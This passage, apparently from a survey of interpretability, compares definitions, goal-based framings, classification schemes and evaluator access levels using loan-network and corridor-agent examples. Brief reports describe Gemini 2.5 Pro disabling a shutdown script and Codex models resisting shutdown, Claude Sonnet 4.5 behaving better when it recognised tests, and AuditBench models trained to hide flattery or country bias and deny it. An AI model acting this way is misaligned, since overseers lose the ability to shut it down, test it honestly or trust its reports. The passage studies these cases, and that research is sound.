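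Matching activations is too weak a condition by itself. The spare unit in Network 2 has the right value of A for all eight applicants, so a researcher who only compared values could wrongly conclude that the network computes its decisions from A. Elsewhere in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule out this mistake by requiring the explanation to match the model's causal structure at every stage. This requirement is much closer to causal abstraction. It also needs something like an alignment map, since a true-or-false variable can't directly match a list of decimal numbers.

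Their account of representation also excludes the spare unit. Following earlier work by Harding, they say a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be made to misrepresent the property. The spare unit meets only the first requirement, whereas the unit for "income and low debt" in Network 1 meets all three. That unit is on for exactly the applicants who have both. If an engineer removes its information by holding it at 0, the network refuses people who qualify on income and debt. If the engineer copies a 1 into it from such a person, the network approves an applicant with none of the three facts.

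### Rival definitions and the missing reader

Geiger and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as providing intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify the opaque low-level details of a model. Both this definition and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's require explanations to be causal and testable, but only this one requires them to be intelligible. A correct causal account with a million steps could meet all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions even if no reader could understand it. Such an account would not be a good explanation by the standard of Ayonrinde's position paper.

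In their joint paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat intelligibility as a conjecture about networks, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of what is important. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that no explanation could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that it is true, and they accept that researchers should reconsider the whole programme if even the weak form is false. Keeping the conjecture separate from the definition has the advantage that an explanation can be correct before anyone has learned the concepts it uses, but it also means that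 someone could satisfy the definition without making a network any easier to understand.

The 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues differs more from the mechanistic one, since it covers all models and defines interpretability partly in terms of the user. It ignores hidden units, so it does not distinguish the two loan networks. This is adequate for an applicant who wants to predict or contest a decision, but not for the engineer, who could know the rule perfectly and still change the wrong unit.

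Ayonrinde and Jaburi do consider the interpreter when they discuss what makes one explanation better than another. They argue that explanations depend on theory, even when the method looks automatic. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for instance, has already assumed that features are rarely active and combine by simple addition. Explanations also depend on values, because someone has to decide how precise they should be. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that someone must also choose a metric for precision. This choice matters in the loan table, where the spare unit scores highest of the three failed candidates across all 64 swaps but lowest across the 12 that should change the decision. They suggest that a rough account may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about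 a critical system would need a much more exact one.

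## Interpretability as whatever serves a stated purpose

Whether an explanation of the lender's network is good enough depends on who wants it and what for. Some researchers conclude that people should start from the purpose instead of looking for one definition of interpretability, and should use whichever method serves that purpose best, whatever it is called.

### Why a definition might be unnecessary or harmful

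The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word "interpretability" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, and she doubts that it usefully unites the problems people discuss under it. People who demand interpretability usually want it as a means to something else, such as justified or non-discriminatory decisions. Interpreting the model is one possible way to get those, and researchers who treat interpretability as the goal may overlook other ways.

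An auditor who suspects that a lender discriminates by postcode can submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and compare the decisions. With the right pairs, this test would expose the hidden postcode penalty in the points system described earlier, which the auditor would miss by reading the points table.

This test works because the auditor already suspects postcodes. Someone could also have compared the pneumonia model's predictions for patients with and without asthma, but only after thinking of asthma. Krishnan's argument is therefore more convincing when people already know what to test than when they want to use an interpretation to find out.

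Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, reached a similar view in 2023 by thinking about what engineers need. He had drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but he stopped caring about any particular definition. He sees interpretability as a means to an end. An engineer can learn something useful from a test score, an input designed to make the model fail, or a study of the model's circuits. He wants such methods judged on the same task, with no extra credit for being mechanistic.

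In Casper's illustration, two researchers try to fix a fault like one that users found in 2015, when a Google image-recognition service often labelled Black people as gorillas. One researcher uses an intricate method and the other a simple one, and the simple method works better. The story is invented, so it can't show how often simple methods work better. One of Casper's readers pointed out that Google's own solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. That solution avoids the insulting label but doesn't recognise people and animals correctly, so someone still has to choose which task to compare methods on.

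Some people think mechanistic work deserves special status because it might catch an AI system that is secretly waiting to betray its users. Casper replies that AI can cause immense harm without deceiving anyone, and that other methods also help against deception.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote applies similar reasoning to medicine. He considers a model's opacity a problem only to the extent that it may undermine two purposes: making sure the model works beyond its training data, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

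### Five goals

In 2020, Kirk and colleagues proposed a less radical framing that kept "interpretability" as a broad term but sorted methods by the goals they serve. Their five goals are ones that researchers have said they have or have used the methods for. The corridor agent can illustrate all five.

| Goal | Example in the corridor |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | Working out which way the agent will step when the coin is in cell 1 |
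| Assurance of properties | Checking every combination of agent and coin positions to show that the agent always steps toward the coin |
| Persuasion of properties | Convincing an auditor that the agent seeks coins by showing only episodes with the coin in cell 5 |
| Improving performance | Noticing that the agent ignores the coin, and adding training episodes with the coin in cell 1 or 2 |
| Debugging | Discovering that a program meant to place the coin at random always puts it in cell 5 |

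Kirk and colleagues give the example of predicting whether an agent in a simple grid world will smash a red vase. The person making the prediction usually has only a loose description of the situation, since with an exact one they could just run the model. Kirk and colleagues suggest testing this kind of knowledge by asking people to construct inputs that produce a given behaviour, without trying them on the model.

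Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the model has a property, gives the strongest assurance. Influence methods, which find the training examples that most affected a decision, provide weaker evidence. If those examples are unrelated to the case being decided, the model may have learned an accidental pattern.

Persuasion aims only to convince someone of a claim, whether or not it is true. Kirk and colleagues do not recommend this goal, but they include it because some methods may serve it by accident. They were concerned about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, because earlier studies had suggested that some maps might not depend on the model's parameters.

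Judging interpretability by purpose alone also has a weakness when the purpose is persuasion. A misleading picture that convinces an auditor has served its presenter's purpose, so calling it a bad interpretation requires a standard that does not depend on that purpose, such as faithfulness.

Debugging means looking for places where a system departs from its design, or for a false assumption behind the design, such as the belief that all the training labels are correct. It overlaps with improving performance, but a model can match its design exactly and still perform badly.

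### Why a human has to be involved

Kirk and colleagues also require that an interpretability method enable a human to reach one of the five goals, instead of reaching it directly. This second condition excludes techniques that directly improve a model's performance, such as adding layers to a network or using a better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training). Improving performance is one of the five goals and the aim of most machine learning research, so without the condition these techniques would count as interpretability.

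Suppose a researcher sees from a visualisation that the corridor agent ignores the coin, and so moves the coin in some training episodes. The visualisation has enabled a human to improve the agent. An automatic search over training settings might make the same change without anyone learning what was wrong, in which case the search would only be a form of optimisation.

Methods differ in how much work they leave to the human. Automatic verification requires little from a person beyond deciding what to verify, while a saliency map leaves most of the work to the person looking at it. Assurance involves a human almost by definition, because it is people who want to be assured. Kirk and colleagues would also consider letting AI agents stand in for the people they act for.

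They say their framing does not provide necessary and sufficient conditions, and they are not sure a strict dividing line would be useful. Their caution seems right, because the same method can count as interpretability in one use and not in another. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics project that used influence methods to find harmful training demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. The method meets the human condition if an engineer studies the flagged demonstrations and decides which to remove, but probably not if a script deletes them automatically.

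### Turning understanding into a task

Many methods aim at general understanding instead of a particular goal. One is the Activation Atlas, a visual map of what an image-recognition network responds to. Kirk and colleagues doubt that anyone can distinguish such understanding from a mere feeling of understanding without seeing whether people can use it for one of the five goals. The Activation Atlas passed this test because people used it to work out how to fool the network by laying one natural image over another.

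Kirk and colleagues also charted existing methods by the goals they serve and whether they enable humans to reach those goals. The chart showed which methods served similar goals and revealed problems in earlier versions of the framing. Kirk and colleagues suggest adding further attributes, such as the access a method needs. For each empty cell in the resulting table, researchers can then ask whether a method there would be useful and what it might look like.

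In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (not the survey by Rudin and colleagues with the same main title), Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) propose a procedure for matching methods to uses. They observe that researchers optimise narrow technical measures while promising broad benefits such as "trust" or "debugging". They would rather treat each method like a medical diagnostic test. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a broad understanding of the patient's health.

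Their classification has eight technical objectives. These come from four kinds of question, each of which can be local or global:

- **Feature attribution:** how much does each feature affect the prediction, compared with some baseline input?
- **Counterfactuals:** what low-cost change would produce the desired prediction?
- **Approximation:** what simpler function gives similar predictions in a chosen region?
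- **Sample importance:** which training examples most influenced the prediction?

Chen and colleagues have no separate category for models that people can read directly, because they see these models as another way of answering the same questions. The other side of the classification consists of target use cases, which are real problems specific enough to test. Few methods had a proven link to a use case, so the paper's diagram shows a cloud between the two sides.

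In their hypothetical example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. Working with an interpretability researcher, the data scientist narrows this goal to a specific concern, that the model may detect tennis rackets by detecting the people who usually hold them. After checking that simpler diagnostics are not enough, they choose two methods to compare. One finds the patches of an image that would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket. The other, Grad-CAM, highlights influential regions.

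They first check that each method meets its technical objective, then test whether it helps with the rackets. They create datasets with and without an artificial link between two objects, so they know which models have learned to rely on the wrong object. A computer can measure how strongly each explanation highlights that object. Finally, data scientists use the explanations to try to pick out the faulty models. A method that does well on the technical check may still not help them do this.

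The CoinRun agents had a similar fault, and moving the coin was enough to reveal it. This supports Chen and colleagues' advice to try conventional diagnostics before interpretability methods.

### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence. It uses "proxy tasks", experiments on current models that stand in for the real goal, to measure progress. It tries the simplest methods first, and usually allows about two weeks of exploratory work before asking whether it has produced anything testable.

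The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed to this change. Its researchers spent much of 2024 working on them, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a limited number of features. The researchers now think this taught them little about whether the features were useful, and that practical tests taught them far more. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training prompts. Linear probes, a much simpler method, did better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple methods could match autoencoders even on tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding accidental correlations.

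Nanda and colleagues made autoencoders a lower priority but still consider them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Krishnan's argument does not rule out this kind of need.

Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. In tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not do better. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that such a vector could also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour rather than reveal it, though they doubt that this happened here.

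The researchers' understanding of what was happening in the model was very incomplete, so Nanda and colleagues classify the project as work on model internals but not as interpretability. Their team used to require that work both use a model's internals and seek to understand the model, but now either is enough. The work it takes on includes reading a model's chain of thought, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes.

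The team used this method to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. This result is consistent with confusion, but also with a model that prioritises its task unless told otherwise. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some programming-focused Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

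Orgad and colleagues want a similar standard for the whole field. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. By an action they mean a decision that people would not otherwise have made, which resembles the human condition of Kirk and colleagues. They judge work on how precisely it specifies the action (concreteness) and how well the evidence shows that the action is useful (validation).

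For the first loan network, "hold the guarantor unit at 0 to stop accepting guarantors" is a concrete interpretation, and running the altered network on all eight kinds of applicant would validate it. A claim like "this hidden unit may matter for policy" is neither concrete nor validated. Orgad and colleagues also ask researchers to compare their methods with ordinary ones, such as prompting or further training. If the application has a separate field for a guarantor, the lender can leave it blank, so the interpretation adds something only when there is no such field.

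Their evidence suggests that the field often falls short of this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also concede that their successful examples, which include some of their own earlier work on editing models, are a small fraction of the literature. Unlike the DeepMind team, they do not report changing their own research. They offer a checklist for other researchers and accept that exploratory work remains necessary.

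### The reply that theory pays off later

A fixed task can only test a method for uses that someone has already thought of. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, warns against dismissing a field because it has no obvious application. He points out that people considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption, and neural networks until recently. He also argues that interpretability has already improved models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of network.

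Potts's list of late successes includes only fields that succeeded, so it can't show how often neglected theories succeed. He also concedes that he has no success story in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, mechanistic analysis played no part. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He also asks the field for more concrete improvements to models, so he is closer to the pragmatists than his defence of theory might suggest.

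Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, responds directly to the DeepMind team. He compares practical interpretability to glassmaking in Murano, Venice, where artisans were making spectacles by 1600. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed Venetian senators distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter, which he might have missed if he had kept to a fixed task.

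After a reader objected that this made Galileo's curiosity seem idle, Bau added that Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The revised story is easier to reconcile with the pragmatic approach, because Nanda and colleagues accept testing a prediction as a proxy task even when the aim is understanding. They also accept that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They want more pragmatic work because they expect researchers to favour curiosity-driven science anyway, though they find it hard to tell how many people are trying to reverse-engineer networks.

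*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the goal that the DeepMind team gave up. Gao argues that someone who understands a program has a better idea of which changes might break it than someone who changes its settings until it works, who can't tell when it will fail again. Gao expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

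He also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels. Gao and his collaborators can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison is not direct, because Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the earlier researchers studied an existing model.

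According to Gao, every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. But he has no exact definition of "full understanding", and one critic replied that no person could keep all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Researchers with a specific task can set this problem aside, because they can judge their work by its results on that task. Researchers who want to understand a network before they know how they will use that understanding still need a definition.

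## How interpretation methods are classified

Researchers classify interpretation methods by attributes, also called dimensions, such as whether a method needs a model's weights and whether it explains a single decision or the whole model. People can agree on these attributes even if they disagree about what interpretability is. One attribute is which of the five goals above a method serves. The others concern how the method works, who reads the result, and what the method needs access to.

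### The attributes in common use

Developers can make a model interpretable by restricting its form, as Rudin recommends, or someone can explain it after training (post-hoc). *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) calls the first approach "ante-hoc" and lists decision trees, rule-based models and linear regression among its usual examples, provided they are small. A tree with thousands of branches may also need a post-hoc explanation. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a section of an online textbook, gives it as an example of a post-hoc method that also works on decision trees.

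A local explanation covers one decision, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Some authors add a middle level for a group of cases, such as all applicants without a guarantor. Calling an explanation "global" can overstate its scope, because the word often means "across a dataset". An account that correctly describes every step the corridor agent took in training still leaves out what the agent does when the coin is in cell 1.

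A model-agnostic method works on any kind of model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. A model-specific method relies on something that only certain models have, such as the gradients of a neural network, which measure how much the output changes when an input or internal value changes slightly. The textbook counts reading a decision tree as a model-specific method. Speith applies the distinction only to post-hoc methods, so in his scheme reading a decision tree is neither model-agnostic nor model-specific.

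Methods also differ in what they produce. The textbook's list includes numbers or charts that summarise each feature, a model's internal parts, data points, and simpler models that stand in for complicated ones. Some results fit two categories. For example, the weights of a linear model are both internal parts and summaries of its features. The form of the output affects who can use it. A typical data point is more helpful if it is a photograph than if it is a row of several hundred measurements. Speith adds that text takes time to read, so it is a poor choice for someone who has to decide quickly.

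Most methods examine a finished model, but some examine training, for instance by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save during training. Early checkpoints of the corridor agent might step at random, while later ones might always step right. The distinction between a finished model and its training is hard to apply to a system that keeps learning while in use.

Finally, some methods need ground truth, meaning the correct answers. Permutation importance needs it to measure how much worse a model's predictions become when a feature's values are shuffled. Network Dissection, which matches the units of an image network with concepts, needs images in which people have labelled individual pixels. A method that covers part of an image and records how the output changes needs no labels. Whether a method needs ground truth matters more for agents, because in most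 environments nobody knows the best action in each state.

### How the schemes themselves differ

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or discussed classifications, and found four ways of building one. Some authors sort methods by how they extract information, such as by altering inputs or using gradients, which he thinks suits people who want to develop new methods. Others sort by result, such as feature importance, a simpler substitute model or a set of examples, which suits people choosing a method for an application. A third group uses separate dimensions like those above. The fourth mixes these approaches, usually dividing methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, then into model-agnostic and model-specific, and finally into explanations by simplification, feature relevance or visualisation, and "local" explanations.

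The last four categories describe different aspects of a method, so one method can belong to several. LIME belongs to all four because it builds a simple model of a single decision to show which features mattered, often as a picture. The papers Speith compared variously call it a surrogate model, an explanation by simplification and a feature importance method. The first two labels mean the same thing, and the third describes what the reader gets. One paper classifies counterfactual explanations as "local" and another as "example-based", and both labels are correct.

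Two classifications contradict each other on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as based on perturbation (altering inputs) and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller classify Integrated Gradients as based on perturbation and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the network's structure. Each method compares two inputs and also uses the network's internals, so a scheme that allows only one label per method omits one of these features.

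Speith proposes keeping the dimensions separate, adding one for how a method works and another for its result, and allowing several labels within a dimension. This removes most of the conflicts he found but makes the classification longer. He warns that a list by Sokol and Flach, with more than 30 dimensions, no longer gives an overview, so he also proposes a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

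Many classifications still mix different criteria. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes behavioural, attributional, concept-based and mechanistic interpretability. "Behavioural" refers to the evidence a method uses, while "concept-based" refers to the terms in which it gives an explanation. A researcher who names a sparse autoencoder's features and then traces how they affect one another is doing both concept-based and mechanistic work.

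Official definitions have not settled the vocabulary. NIST's definitions, described earlier, don't determine whether a method is local or what access to the model it needs. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) brought together 18 experts from technical and social fields and found that the meaning of "transparent" varies between these fields. In EU legislation it means giving people meaningful information about a system's logic, whereas developers usually mean that someone can follow its mechanics. For a car, the legal sense would concern what the driver knows about starting, steering and stopping, rather than how the pistons work, which is the developers' sense.

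### A classification that is also a definition

In a third work with the main title *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) classify methods and give three criteria for judging them. They define interpretable machine learning as using models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Under this definition, the goal is to use the model to understand the subject the data describe, such as disease or lending.

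Errors can arise when the model misrepresents the data or when the interpretation misrepresents the model. Predictive accuracy measures how well the model avoids the first error. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is the degree to which an interpretation captures what the model has learned. The third criterion, relevancy, requires the interpretation to give a particular audience insight into their chosen problem.

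An exact account of a loan network has perfect descriptive accuracy even if the lender's rule predicts repayment poorly. Descriptive accuracy is enough for a regulator investigating the lender, but an economist studying repayment also needs the rule to predict it well.

Murdoch and colleagues use the criteria to explain the division between built-in and post-hoc methods. Restricting a model's form raises descriptive accuracy but may lower predictive accuracy. A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged, so it can affect only descriptive accuracy and relevancy. They also divide built-in methods by how they restrict the model. Other researchers used the records of 12,586 patients to build a rule list for predicting strokes. It has seven if-then statements, so a person can simulate all of it. The pneumonia model that revealed the asthma problem was modular. It used 46 features, and researchers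 could plot the contribution of each feature or pair of features separately.

Stability matters more under their definition than in mechanistic work. When neuroscientists used networks to find images that excite particular brain cells in macaques, they fitted eighteen models and looked for an image on which the models agreed. A pattern that appeared in only one network might have reflected only that network, not the brain. For the same reason, Geiger and colleagues would be interested in the hidden units that distinguish the two loan networks, but an economist would learn nothing about lending from them.

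A model's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that conclusions about what it describes are correct. In a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an early statistical model gave Asian applicants a significant weight of −0.418. When an expert for Harvard added other variables, the effect of race was no longer significant. Anyone could read both models correctly, but Murdoch and colleagues point out that neither was enough to establish what caused the admissions decisions.

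### What readers know and what they need

Relevancy depends on the audience, which many classifications describe with a single word such as "expert", "novice" or "developer". Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that these labels do not separate what people know from what they want. Doctors and patients are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations. A scale from novice to expert does not account for a patient's experience of living with the disease.

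They divide knowledge into three types. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, which they call the milieu. For the lender's network, the nine combinations might be:

| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | How training adjusts weights | Using a standard software toolkit | A feel for which settings usually work |
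| Lending | Credit law | Working with scoring software | Having been refused a loan |
| Milieu | The history of discrimination in housing | Using other automated services | A neighbourhood's experience with banks |

They describe needs separately, on three levels. Two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, lie behind almost all the work they read. Below these are seven objectives:

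- debugging or improving the model;
- complying with rules;
- deciding how to act on an output;
- justifying such an action;
- finding out how one's data are used;
- learning about the subject;
- contesting a decision.

The five tasks at the lowest level are judging whether a prediction is reliable, detecting mistaken or discriminatory behaviour, finding out what information the model uses, finding out how each factor affects the output, and learning the model's strengths and limits. One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for example, can help an applicant contest a refusal and help a bank comply with the law.

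The separation matters because job titles don't determine people's needs. Debugging, usually treated as a developer's concern, can also matter to a refused loan applicant, who may be the only person who knows that the lender's record of their debts is wrong. The applicant needs to see which facts the model used, in words that require no knowledge of machine learning. Suresh and colleagues also argue that an explanation of a lending model is incomplete if it mentions skewed data but not the policies that skewed them, such as redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

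They tested the framework on 58 papers and found that it could consistently describe the people and needs in them. Only two of the papers involved personal knowledge of machine learning, while 23 involved instrumental knowledge of it. It would take an experiment to show whether explanations designed with the framework's vocabulary help people more.

### When the reader is an AI system

Suresh and colleagues assumed that the audience was human. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, instead designed models for AI agents that analyse data. (The "agentic interpretability" of Kim and colleagues is the reverse, with an AI system explaining itself to a person.)

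Each model in *Agentic-imodels* prints a text description of itself, and a language model uses only this text to answer questions about that model's behaviour. For example, one linear model prints roughly y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. When asked for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the language model should answer 5.97. Other questions are about which features matter, or which input would produce a given output. A model's score is the share of questions the language model answers correctly. This is forward and counterfactual simulation with a language model in place of human volunteers.

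A coding agent then repeatedly rewrote the models to improve both this score and their predictions. On new questions, the most accurate existing model scored 0.17 and ordinary linear regression scored 0.69. One of the new models scored 0.71 and predicted almost as well as the most accurate existing model. When four AI data analysts received a set of the new models, their work on 13 datasets improved by 8% to 73%, according to another language model that compared it with analyses by human experts.

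Some of the gains were false because certain models had the answers to the development questions written into their descriptions, which Singh and colleagues discovered by using new questions. Several of the best models also print a simplified equation but make predictions with a more precise one. Such a model looks interpretable by construction, but the printed equation is a post-hoc summary. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures what people would understand.

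An AI reader may also fail to use good information. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with a tool in which a second model wrote varied openings for the target model to continue. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested alone did not help the investigator, which sometimes ignored the tool, was distracted by irrelevant output, or failed to draw a conclusion from the evidence. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might do better.

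*Pando* (2026) reports a more favourable result for methods that use internals. Language models saw ten of a target model's decisions, inferred its rule and predicted new decisions. Adding the output of a gradient-based method raised their accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The target's own stated reasons helped more when they were faithful but made predictions worse when they were not. "AI agent" is too coarse a label for an audience, as "expert" is for people, because the same tool can help one agent on one task and be useless to another.

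### A ladder of access

People can use a method only if they have the access it requires. The table lists the common levels of access from least to most, using the corridor agent as an example.

| Access | What it adds | Methods it permits | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | Past inputs and outputs | Looking for patterns; fitting a simple model to past decisions | With the coin always in cell 5, both policies look the same |
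| Queries | Outputs for inputs the investigator chooses | Perturbation methods, LIME, counterfactuals, paired tests for discrimination | Ask which way the agent steps when the coin is in cell 1 |
| Weights | All parameters, activations and gradients | Gradient-based maps, feature visualisation, interchange interventions, sparse autoencoders | Test whether a unit for "coin to the right" affects the step |
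| Training data and checkpoints | What the model learned from, and its earlier versions | Influence functions; finding out when a behaviour appeared | Discover that the coin never moved during training |
| Runnable environment | What happens after each action | Running whole episodes under changed conditions | Put the coin in cell 1 and see where the agent ends up |

The order is only approximate. Langosco and colleagues needed an environment where they could move the coin, but they didn't need the weights to see the agent run past it. Someone with the weights and no environment could enter any of the corridor's few states by hand, but would find it hard to draw realistic CoinRun screens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) handles this by treating access to the model as a sequence, in which each level includes the one before, and listing source code, training data and internal test results separately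 as "outside-the-box" access.

That sequence runs from black-box access, which allows only queries, through grey-box to white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes grey-box access as a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access as including all activations and gradients and the ability to train the model further. The paper classifies information about the model and the time allowed for testing as separate attributes, since an evaluator with full access for three days may not have time to design a new test.

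### What outside evaluators receive

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of the most advanced models often had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought, and usually days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to provide "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they believe match the code's wording:

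| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Wording in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" |

Some evaluators gained much more access later in the year. In October, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's access goes far beyond querying the model, but without the architecture it isn't "white-box" as *Frontier AI Auditing* defines the term. Anthropic is planning three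 tiers of access. METR is in the highest, while SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Depending on the evaluation, the assessors can see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Goodfire will analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training, which requires at least the third and fourth rungs of the ladder. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but objects that they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

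Evaluators also can't always publish everything they see. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its talks, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve whole reports. Under the terms announced later, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers of a published report may therefore be unable to check the evidence behind its conclusions.

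### Five methods side by side

The attributes are most useful for comparing methods that look unrelated. A perturbation saliency map shows how much altering each part of an input changes the output. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had more or less weight. Feature visualisation adjusts an image until a chosen unit in a network responds strongly.

| | Shallow decision tree | Perturbation saliency map | Influence functions | Feature visualisation | Sparse autoencoder |
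|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in or post-hoc | Built in | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| Local or global | Both | Local | Local, though users can combine results | Global | Both |
| Kind of model | Trees | Any | Models with gradients | Neural networks | Neural networks |
| Output | Rules | Heat map | Training examples | Artificial images | Features that still need names |
| What it examines | Finished model | Finished model | Effect of training data on the finished model | Finished model or a checkpoint | Finished model or a checkpoint |
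| Ground truth | To train the tree, not to read it | None | Labels of the training data | None | None |
| Likely audience | People who know what the features mean | People who can read the input | Developers | Researchers | Researchers and AI agents |
| Least access needed | The tree itself | Queries | Weights and training data | Weights | Activations on many inputs |

Some entries are open to dispute. Murdoch and colleagues discuss influence functions among methods for whole datasets, because researchers have used them to search training data for wrong labels, but each calculation concerns a particular prediction. The entry for autoencoders also leaves out a practical difficulty. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually scan a large body of text for passages that activate it, which *From Input to Output* (2026) describes as a lot of work when they care about only a few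 features.

A researcher can use the table to rule out methods. An auditor who can only submit applications to a lender can make a saliency map but can't use the other three post-hoc methods. A developer who suspects that clerks recorded some loan decisions incorrectly should consider influence functions, since only they identify particular training examples. The table doesn't show whether a chosen method will be accurate enough.

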